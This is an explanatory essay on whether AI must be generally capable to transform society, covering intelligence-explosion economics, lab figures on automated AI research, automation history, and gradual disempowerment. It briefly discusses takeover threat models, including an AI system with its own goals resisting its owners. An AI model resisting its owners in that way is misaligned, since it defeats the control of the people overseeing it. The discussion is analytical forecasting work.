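Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. The first term measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The product represents the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and that AI then finds better algorithms. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is R divided by A, so growth slows if a 1 percent rise in A raises R by less than 1 percent.

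Suppose the total is 0.8 and efficiency takes twelve months to double for the first time. The second doubling takes about fourteen months and the third about sixteen, so progress gradually slows even though AI is still helping with research. If the total is 1.2, the second doubling takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Physical limits would stop any real process long before that point, but efficiency might increase greatly first.

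*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, r, for the case in which AI does all the research. Roughly, r is the number of times that efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. The paper cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

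These estimates support the turning-point view, but they come from a period when the computing available to human researchers was growing rapidly. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers' ideas and how much from the bigger experiments that the added computing made possible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contrasts Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky with skeptics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, who think that diminishing returns or other constraints will prevent any rapid takeoff.

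### Why more researchers may not be enough

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and an AI system can't copy computers as easily as it can copy itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. In its baseline model, thinking and computing are strong substitutes. Researchers with little computing can think harder and run fewer or smaller experiments, so automated researchers could speed up progress using existing computers.

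The second model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. With it, Whitfill and Wu find an elasticity of substitution of about zero, meaning that extra researchers contribute almost nothing without extra computing. The same data therefore leads to opposite conclusions depending on whether small experiments reveal enough about large models. Chan and colleagues think this question is open. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

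*AI 2027* assumes that computing will be a serious constraint. In June of the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent to run experiments. Its algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast. Half of that progress normally comes from increases in computing, which have not sped up.

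Training time is another constraint. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, so a company can't immediately put every new idea into its next generation of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its earlier model, and very fast takeoffs became less likely when it added the delay in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The need for human judgment may also slow progress if AI can run experiments but is bad at choosing them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the strength of the loop eventually depends on the weaker of two gains: the gain from running more AI labor on the same hardware and the gain from reducing the share of tasks that only people can do.

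None of these constraints rules out an intelligence explosion, but they make Good's conclusion depend on quantities nobody had measured in 1965. If r were below 1, strong AI could replace every AI researcher without causing an explosion. The first two mechanisms would still transform work, since people would have few jobs to move to and companies could copy their machines.

### How much AI research is automated

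AI companies now publish some figures on the use of AI in their own research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI says practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says AI assists almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas.

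The 26 percent is the most useful of these, because writing 80 percent of the code may save much less than 80 percent of the effort. Even if that quarter of the work took no human time and people did the rest at their old pace, they would finish all the work only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work it doesn't complete on its own, or smaller, since people have to check the results. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The figures also come from companies with an interest in looking advanced, and several of the paper's authors work for such companies.

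Estimates of the actual speed-up vary a lot. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* collects several of them:

| Estimate | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| METR study of coding, which METR thinks is biased downward | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for all AI research labor | 1.7 times |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's median for coding | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 times |

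METR thinks its figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and a constant tendency to exaggerate would not produce that rise by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to compare current figures with the condition for acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models currently gain about 15 points a year. By their estimate, the loop would sustain itself if each point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 percent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so even the 9 percent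 is uncertain. But they find that the productivity gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Current evidence therefore shows that AI does a lot of AI research, but that an intelligence explosion has not begun. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) similarly concludes that AI agents can now run a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper, but that it is still unclear how much more efficient self-improving systems can make frontier research.

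The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. In late 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the middle of 2026, the group judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is closer to the scenario than most readers would have guessed in 2025, but it is little evidence about the intelligence explosion, which the scenario places in 2027.

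### Whether the loop needs strong AI

The formula doesn't require AI to do all the research, let alone everything else in the economy. For a rough estimate of how much it might need to do, suppose AI does a share s of research work and a fixed number of people do the rest, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. A 1 percent increase in AI labor then raises total research effort by s percent, and progress accelerates if s times r is greater than 1. AI would therefore have to do about 53 percent of the work if r is 1.9, and about 83 percent if r is 1.2. If AI labor substitutes for human labor less easily than this assumes, the required share would rise as AI labor became more plentiful.

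The share isn't fixed, though, because better AI takes over more of the work. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, AI takes over tasks a few at a time, each step speeds up the research that leads to the next, and progress accelerates before any system can do everything. Cunningham and colleagues count this model among the foundations of the economics of self-improvement. More recent work by Davidson and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

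METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also predicts very large effects from gradual automation. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032, and most of its simulations show research output rising 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that acceleration from partial automation may be temporary, because the loop can pass the threshold and then weaken when it hits a bottleneck.

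If partial automation of one field is enough, strong AI may be the wrong thing to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor write that we might have AGI while being far from recursive self-improvement, "or vice versa". The first could happen if machines replaced researchers but r was below 1, and the reverse could happen if a system was excellent at AI research but poor at most other things. Good assumed that only a machine better than people at everything could start an explosion, but his argument relied only on the machine's ability to design other machines.

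### From AI research to everything else

A system that is good only at AI research would not do a nurse's job or an accountant's. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which have wider economic value. They point out that narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. AI companies would then get ever better scores on their own benchmarks, but the planner would notice little difference.

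*AI 2027* offers the main reply. In its scenario, the company OpenBrain chooses to focus on AI research first. Once its AI Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain uses it to produce training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks, such as choosing promising research questions and coordinating with thousands of other copies. An AI that beats the best human coders in March 2027 leads to one that beats people at all AI research by August, which leads to one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, on which these dates are based, assumes no increase in the computing used for training. General ability is a goal of AI research, so a machine that excelled at AI research should be able to work out how to build a machine that has it.

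The reply is strongest for skills that a computer can test. Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements of this kind, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. A system can attempt a proof or a program thousands of times and learn from every failure, which nobody could allow in patient care. Chan and colleagues expect that progress in fields such as biology may depend on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

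Alexander and co-authors answer that AI needs so much experience only because it learns inefficiently. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and better algorithms might let machines learn as quickly. One commenter on their essay objected that the teenager may rely on abilities that took millions of years to evolve, and spend the ten hours mostly learning to apply them to driving. If so, building a machine that learns as fast could be much harder than the comparison suggests. Still, automated AI researchers would be looking for better learning algorithms, and a large increase in AI research seems unlikely to leave general ability unchanged. A delay of several years between automated AI research and general ability is much more plausible than a permanent gap.

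In the earlier example with invented numbers, the planner's chance of industrial-scale change by 2045 was 0.8 with strong AI and 0.1 without it. N is the statement that AI will be able to do AI research as well as the best human researchers in time to matter. If strong AI by 2045 has a chance of 0.8 when N is true and 0.3 when it is false, and N affects the outcome only through strong AI, then the chance of industrial-scale change is 0.66 with N and 0.31 without it. That gap of 0.35 is half as large as the gap for strong AI itself, but still large enough to make N a crux. If the planner thinks that automated research would almost certainly lead to strong AI and raises the chance of strong AI given N to 0.95, the gap grows to about 0.46.

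Some effects could come before strong AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a small lead in cyberattack into a decisive one, or that a company might gain more power than existing institutions can check. Both could result from AI that is far ahead in only a few digital fields. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI may not greatly speed up technology, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Growth and employment across the economy are therefore likely to change later than security, and they depend much more on whether narrow ability becomes general.

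The automation of AI research is also a useful warning sign because it should become visible before most of the effects that worry the planner. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that forecasters who expect a long wait for AGI should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and competition gives them reasons not to share what they measure. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast the algorithms are improving, and how spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labor.

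## The view that automation transforms society without strong AI

When the adviser told the planner that the colleges would need rebuilding either way, the adviser was defending the view that machines can transform society by doing much of people's work, even if they never do all of it. This view is older than the field of AI. If it is right, P(T given not S), the chance of transformation without strong AI, is already high, and the planner can start on the colleges without waiting to learn whether strong AI is feasible.

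### Forecasts from Wiener to Ford

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that machines could cause severe unemployment with no abilities beyond those needed for factory work and routine clerical tasks. He expected automatic factories within ten to twenty years, with computers reading the instruments and adjusting the machinery. Whatever feelings such a machine might have, Wiener wrote, it was "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and anyone who competed with it would have to accept the same economic conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke.

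In March 1964, a group of economists, scientists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One of the three revolutions was "cybernation", the group's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The group predicted that most families would no longer be able to rely on jobs for income as industry produced more with fewer people, and asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. American unemployment instead fell from about 5 percent at the time to 3.5 percent in 1969, although a tax cut and the Vietnam War contributed a lot to the fall.

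Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Simon discussed such machines in purely economic terms. He expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, and wages to rise as machines made the economy more productive. He concluded this too quickly, since comparative advantage guarantees some trade but not a living wage. Simon was confident about strong AI and forecast a fairly ordinary economy, while the 1964 group forecast upheaval from machines that could barely read. Learning whether strong AI was feasible would not have changed either forecast much.

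Nilsson, who later proposed the employment test, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought most people would rather do something other than their jobs and should welcome this change. He saw the hard problem as how people would get an income once machines did the work.

Ted Kaczynski murdered three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto after he threatened more killings. In it, he considered what would happen if computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, and what would happen if they don't. If they succeed, he expected people either to drift into dependence on the machines' decisions or to live under a tiny elite that no longer needs them. If they fail, he expected machines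 to take over the simpler tasks anyway and leave "an increasing surplus of human workers at the lower levels of ability".

In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford applied the argument to educated workers. He thought a radiologist's job would be easier to automate than a housekeeper's, because the radiologist mostly recognizes patterns in images while the housekeeper has to handle thousands of different objects in cluttered rooms. He also argued that workers are customers, so firms that automate enough jobs will destroy the demand for their own products. This second argument is weaker, because the money a firm saves on wages goes to someone as lower prices, higher profits or other people's pay, and most of it gets spent or invested. Demand could shift from family cars to data centers and yachts without falling overall. That would be a big social change,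 but a different one from the collapse Ford feared.

The mass unemployment that Wiener and the 1964 group expected did not arrive on their schedule. This should lower our confidence in similar forecasts today, though by less than it first appears, because the earlier machines could do much less. The forecasts were also much less accurate about the number of jobs than about how the work itself would change. A bookkeeper from 1950 would recognize very little in an accounts office in 2026.

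### Machines that don't work the way people do

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov could examine only a tiny fraction as many and relied on judgment to choose which moves to consider. Nobody knew how to program judgment like his, but Deep Blue won without it. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard Susskind, who advises courts on technology, and the economist Daniel Susskind use this match to explain the "AI fallacy", their term for the assumption that a machine can perform as well as an expert only by copying how the expert thinks.

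A machine can automate a task without doing it the way a person does. A dishwasher cleans dishes by spraying hot water inside a closed box, so nobody had to build a robot that could stand at a sink and scrub.

In *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*, Susskind (2018) extends the point from tasks to whole professions. He told an audience of neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons, and that in fifty years or so non-invasive treatments may have replaced brain surgery. If so, it won't matter whether a robot can ever hold a scalpel as steadily as a surgeon. Professionals often list the tasks in their job, notice that machines can't do many of them, and conclude that they are safe. Susskind thinks this reasoning is deeply flawed, because a new way of getting the same result may not involve those tasks.

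His best example is the online court. He says a robot that could deliver a moving closing speech is light years away. But in an online court, the parties submit their evidence and arguments electronically, and a human judge sends back a decision. Advocates no longer give speeches, even though no machine has learned to give one. The technology is hardly more advanced than email, so the example does not assume that machines have any general ability.

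This view assumes a lot of general ability in the people who redesign the court. They have to understand what litigants need, what the law requires and which parts of a hearing they can safely drop. Such a redesign takes years, and people have to do it again for schools, clinics and building sites. Susskind shows that a machine's failure to imitate us is poor evidence that a job is safe from automation, but he doesn't show that every job has a shortcut. Chess had one because its rules are fixed and a computer can check who has won.

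Susskind also concedes that some ways of working may be valuable in themselves, though he struggles to find examples. The home health aide, from Nilsson's list of occupations, is a good candidate. An elderly client wants clean sheets and the right pills but may also want someone to visit, so a system that delivered only the sheets and pills would leave out part of the outcome. Outcome-thinking should therefore predict more change for tax accountants than for nurses. Susskind reports that fifty million Americans were already filing their taxes with online tools, and few of them seemed to miss personal contact with an adviser.

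### Where displaced workers have gone

Machines have taken over many tasks, yet most adults still have jobs. Economists usually explain this by saying that people have moved to new tasks. The labor economist David Autor noted in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that farming's share of American workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000 without leaving the other 39 percent idle. In later research, Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940.

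Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned this into a theory of two competing forces. Automation displaces people from old tasks, while new tasks in which people have the advantage bring them back. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimates both forces for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent. Over thirty years, this gap adds up to about 10 percent, before allowing for the extra demand from higher productivity.

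These estimates count against both a forecast of mass unemployment and the idea that new tasks always make up for those lost to automation. New tasks kept pace with lost ones for forty years and then fell behind, well before AI could write competent prose.

A simple model shows what the balance depends on. Suppose that each year a share n of all the work in the economy consists of new tasks, which people do first, and that machines take over each task after L years. Once this has gone on for long enough, people do a share of the work equal to

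n × L

If n is 2 percent (an invented figure) and L is 40 years, people do 80 percent of the work. Their share falls to 20 percent if L is 10 years and to 2 percent if L is one year. These percentages measure tasks, not pay. If the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks for everything else, the people who do them might earn a great deal.

Strong AI would bring L close to zero, because it could do a new task as soon as anyone thought of it. But L can also become very short without strong AI, if engineers can quickly build a specialized system for each new task. If every new occupation lasted eighteen months, workers would have nearly as hard a time as they would with strong AI, and colleges would have a harder one, because they would have to keep writing new courses. In 2026 the planner can observe roughly how long AI companies take to automate a task after they start trying. That estimate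 may be more useful for deciding what to teach than an opinion on whether machines will ever do everything.

Automation can transform society even when it creates new work. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. The Industrial Revolution created plenty of new work, but for two generations most of the gains went to owners of capital, a change that job counts alone would not have shown.

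### How big a change counts

The Industrial Revolution also shows that machines with no intelligence can transform a society. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) counts two transitions of the largest kind in about 10,000 years, the agricultural and the industrial, with one of them in the last 300. A random nineteen-year period has about a 0.4 percent chance of containing the start of such a transition at the 10,000-year rate, and about a 6 percent chance at the rate of the last 300 years. The invented example, which gave industrial-scale change a 10 percent chance without strong AI, was therefore generous, unless AI that falls short of strong AI makes such change more likely than it was in the past.

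Karnofsky, who was then choosing causes for the Open Philanthropy Project to fund, thought there was. His basic definition of transformative AI asks only that it bring about a transition at least as big as either of those two. Because this leaves a lot of room for judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
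- It could perform, without help and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of total wages.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that becomes advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

These conditions require very different amounts of general ability. An AI scientist would need to be very good at reading papers, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, but it could be very bad at looking after a toddler. AI that could do most of the work of 2016 would need to be nearly as broad as strong AI. Karnofsky fixed the list of tasks at 2016, so AI could meet this condition while most people worked at jobs that appeared later. Surveillance might need very little breadth. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10 percent, partly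 because it could come about in many ways, some of which would not require machines to copy most of what human brains do.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who study how to forecast AI's effects, thought that a single category covered too much. Nuclear weapons, electricity and the Industrial Revolution all transformed something, but the changes were of very different sizes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore propose three levels:

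| Level | The change it could bring | Past comparison | Possible AI route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | Wider use of existing AI for surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, usually with a rise in productivity across the economy | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate through ordinary language; automated decisions in business, healthcare and robotics |
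| Radically transformative AI | All of the above, plus radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that had seemed practically irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks; automation of large parts of science |

All three levels require a "practically irreversible" change, one that no group could undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources. Removing electricity now would cut off hospitals and trade and probably kill a huge number of people, and nobody can make governments forget how to build nuclear weapons. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is just as hard to get rid of, so a change must also be broad and extreme to be important.

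The irreversibility criterion is more useful to historians than to planners. Suppose that AI halves accountants' pay for fifteen years, after which the profession recovers. This change wouldn't count as transformative at any level because it would be reversible, but it would ruin many careers and empty several of the planner's colleges. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly exclude racial and gender bias in software because, they say, people can reverse it to a significant degree.

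The paper's examples show fairly clearly that the need for general ability grows with the size of the change. At the narrow level, wider use of existing AI may be enough. At the middle level, AI could have an effect like that of electricity, which has no abilities of its own but transformed most of life because people found so many uses for it. The revised version of the paper suggested that larger language models might be enough for this, which looks like a good guess now that more than a billion people use AI. At the radical level, the main example is AI that does most economically relevant tasks. The paper says this needn't amount to fully human-level intelligence, which is strictly true, but the gap between the two has become quite small.

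Another problem with defining AI by its effects is that nobody can tell beforehand whether a system qualifies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept this and define each level by a system's potential. They don't know why steam power led to a bigger change than electricity did, or whether society would pass through the lower levels before reaching the highest. If it might skip them, planners can't treat a narrow transformation as an early warning of a radical one. Nuclear weapons changed warfare in 1945 and never led directly to anything broader. Karnofsky's detailed definition does somewhat better because it mentions abilities and costs, which a forecaster can measure before society changes. Someone could at least test whether AI can do the tasks that earned half the world's wages in 2016.

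### Many services instead of one machine

Karnofsky's second condition doesn't require one machine to do all the work. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, emphasized this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought forecasters had been too quick to picture advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own, and proposed picturing it instead as *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each do a task, such as translating, recognizing speech or designing aircraft parts.

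Translation shows how capable a single service could be. A translator gets better by knowing more history, chemistry and psychology, so the best possible translation system might draw on more knowledge of the world than any person has. It would still only turn text in one language into text in another. The ability to design new AI systems would not help it translate, so its developers would have no reason to build that in.

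Drexler thought a collection of such services could nonetheless improve itself. He argued that advances in AI will let people automate more and more human tasks, including theparts of AI research that people still do. The improvement happens across a whole industry of tools, none of which has to rewrite itself, whereas Good imagined one machine that designs its own successor. Eventually the collection includes the service of developing new services. A customer describes a need, and the system asks questions, suggests designs, builds one, tests it and monitors how it performs in use.

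Comprehensive services may just be strong AI under another name. Drexler (2019) more or less says so in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, where he writes that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI" and that automated service development is general intelligence. If strong AI means AI that can match people at virtually everything, then a complete collection of services qualifies. It makes no difference to a bookkeeper who has lost one job and can't find another whether one program or four hundred can do all the alternatives.

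The difference between a single agent and a set of separate services matters a great deal for forecasts of catastrophe, many of which rest on the fear that a single system with broad abilities and its own goals might resist its owners. Drexler argued that companies would have little reason to build an unstable, self-modifying agent if they could buy the same results as separate services. He also warned that these services could empower bad actors and help someone build a dangerous agent. His proposal may weaken the case that broad automation would lead to a machine takeover, but not the case that strong AI would end paid work.

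The speed of building new systems also matters before the collection of narrow systems is complete. If a new job appears in 2035, such as checking the care plans that AI writes for home health aides, people will have that work only until a service can do the checking. That could take three years if engineers have to build the service, or a weekend if the development service can build it. This delay is L in the simple model above. For workers, a collection of narrow systems becomes equivalent to strong AI when L gets very short for almost every task. This can happen gradually, so there may be no particular day on which anyone could announce it.

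Forecasters sometimes assume a lot of general ability in scenarios that supposedly don't need it. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies advanced AI scenarios, lists four transformations that would not require high-level AGI: mass unemployment after AI automates a large fraction of tasks, an end to scarcity through narrow AI in the energy industry, a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to defeat its rivals, and a malicious person's AI-designed virus that kills nearly everyone. By "high-level" the group means the top two levels of a Google DeepMind scale, at which AI outperforms at least 99 percent of skilled people or everyone. It thinks transformative AI would probably need only the "competent" level, at which AI beats at least half of skilled adults. But AI that did better than half of skilled adults at almost everything would pass most of Nilsson's employment test, and most employers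 would accept it if it were cheap.

The mass unemployment scenario requires something close to strong AI, at least if the unemployment is to last. The virus scenario requires only expertise in one part of biology and one malicious user. The energy scenario may require only narrow AI to make the discoveries, but cheap energy would not end scarcity by itself, because people would still be short of houses, land and nurses.

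### Surveillance and weapons

Dictatorship is a more interesting case because it has little to do with whether ordinary people can find work. A state that wants to watch everyone has always needed many people to do it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed people to listen to calls and read letters. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of around 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people, and it relied on even more informers.

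Karnofsky suggested that AI could bring a dramatic leap in surveillance by reducing the labor it requires. This takes only narrow abilities, such as transcribing speech, recognizing faces, matching names across databases and flagging the few cases that deserve an officer's attention. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI that already existed when they wrote could irreversibly change the power of states if governments used it widely enough. They add that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. In a democracy, planners could therefore predict it better from proposed surveillance laws than from new AI models.

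The Stasi's history gives reason to doubt that surveillance alone can keep a regime in power. East Germany had files on millions of its citizens and collapsed anyway. A regime also needs people who will make arrests and, if ordered, shoot at crowds, and in Leipzig in October 1989 the security forces held back. AI that reads every message would have helped the Stasi find the organizers earlier, but it would not have replaced police officers who might refuse an order. Replacing them would require robots that can operate in streets and stairwells and systems that can command those robots, which would take much broader abilities. Narrow AI could still make a dictatorship last longer, but I would be cautious about calling the result irreversible.

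Military targeting does not require broader AI than surveillance does. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017, used image recognition to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. Such software can speed up an air campaign without understanding what the war is about. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that drone swarms could alter conflict as irreversibly as nuclear weapons did. That comparison seems too strong. Nuclear weapons changed how great powers behave because nobody has a reliable defense against a large attack, whereas armies can jam drones, shoot them down or send other drones after them. The advantage may shift between attackers and defenders for decades.

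Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that surveillance could still have wider effects if it made authoritarian rule much more robust, as could autonomous weapons if they led to a war between great powers. Neither outcome requires strong AI, so whether strong AI is feasible matters little for forecasting them.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Governments have usually needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power even where they can't vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which that need disappears and people lose control of their societies, without a machine rebellion or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

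On this view, institutions serve people tolerably well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, or refusing to buy from a company. Institutions also need people in order to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. States need people to staff offices, pay taxes and obey most laws without being forced. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, and the ones that ruined their followers tended to die out with them.

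If AI replaces people in these roles, the dependence ends, and the deliberate kinds of control weaken too. A strike puts little pressure on a company that can run without its staff. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because firms that keep people in charge of decisions will lose to faster firms that don't. The winners can then spend some of their profits lobbying against laws that would slow them down.

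In the milder of two possible outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people couldn't afford necessities. The paper compares people in the worst cases to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they can neither understand nor influence.

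Kulveit and colleagues say that the main cause of all this would be machines that outcompete people in "almost all societal functions", including labor, decision-making, art and companionship. That is very close to a definition of strong AI. Their scenario sounds like transformation without strong AI because the change is gradual rather than sudden, but a forecaster who reads "gradual" as "narrow" will badly underestimate how capable the machines in it are.

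Some of the harm could come earlier. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while automation is partial, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Oil states also show that a government can finance itself without AI or taxes on most people's work. But they have still needed human soldiers and police, and some, such as Norway, have remained thoroughly democratic.

Partial automation would also leave people with more power than their share of the work might suggest. If machines do 80 percent of the work in a port, a strike by the dockworkers who do the rest can still close it. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe becomes hard to resist only when employers can replace almost everyone, including the people who might otherwise strike, mutiny or resign. So this forecast depends on strong AI much more than forecasts about surveillance do.

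Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would fight back long before Kulveit and colleagues' scenario reached its end. He points out that the feedback in their scenario only makes things worse. Lost jobs lead to lost political influence, which leads to more lost jobs, and no movement or government interrupts the sequence. He thinks real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and sometimes change course.

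This is a good criticism of the scenario as a prediction, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic pressure would undermine the political and cultural means people could use to coordinate to stop the process. Opponents would have the most leverage while employers and governments still needed them, but the harm would be least visible then, and the case for acting hardest to make.

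Jedlička's other main idea, the "social singularity," bears more directly on feasibility. It is an upheaval that people bring about because they *expect* machines to reach a threshold, whether or not the machines ever do. He models it on a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a smaller version, "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over.

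If enough people believe that strong AI is coming, their belief could change the labor market well before 2045, even if strong AI is impossible. For example, half of the students who would have trained as accountants might choose something else because they have heard that AI will do the job. A few years later, firms can't find enough accountants, so they buy whatever software is available, even if it is worse than the people they would have hired. The students' forecast then looks correct, though AI may be no closer to doing everything an accountant does.

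## The view that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

The firms in that example bought accounting software because they couldn't find accountants. Firms with enough staff usually take much longer to change how they work, even when better technology is already on sale. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general view of AI on this delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, and that faster progress in AI would do little to speed up that change.

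Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to have effects on a similar scale. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species whose abilities alone will determine its effect on society. News that strong AI was feasible would therefore barely change their forecast for 2045.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

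Narayanan and Kapoor use four terms for the path from laboratory to society. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider process through which use grows, which may require new laws, habits and company structures. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split the path in a slightly different way and gave an example and a measure for each stage:

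| Stage | Example | What to measure it with |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators |

Most news about AI reports new capabilities, although planners need to know about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which is easy to grade and which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing is much harder to test because it has no single right answer, and automating it would change the profession far more.

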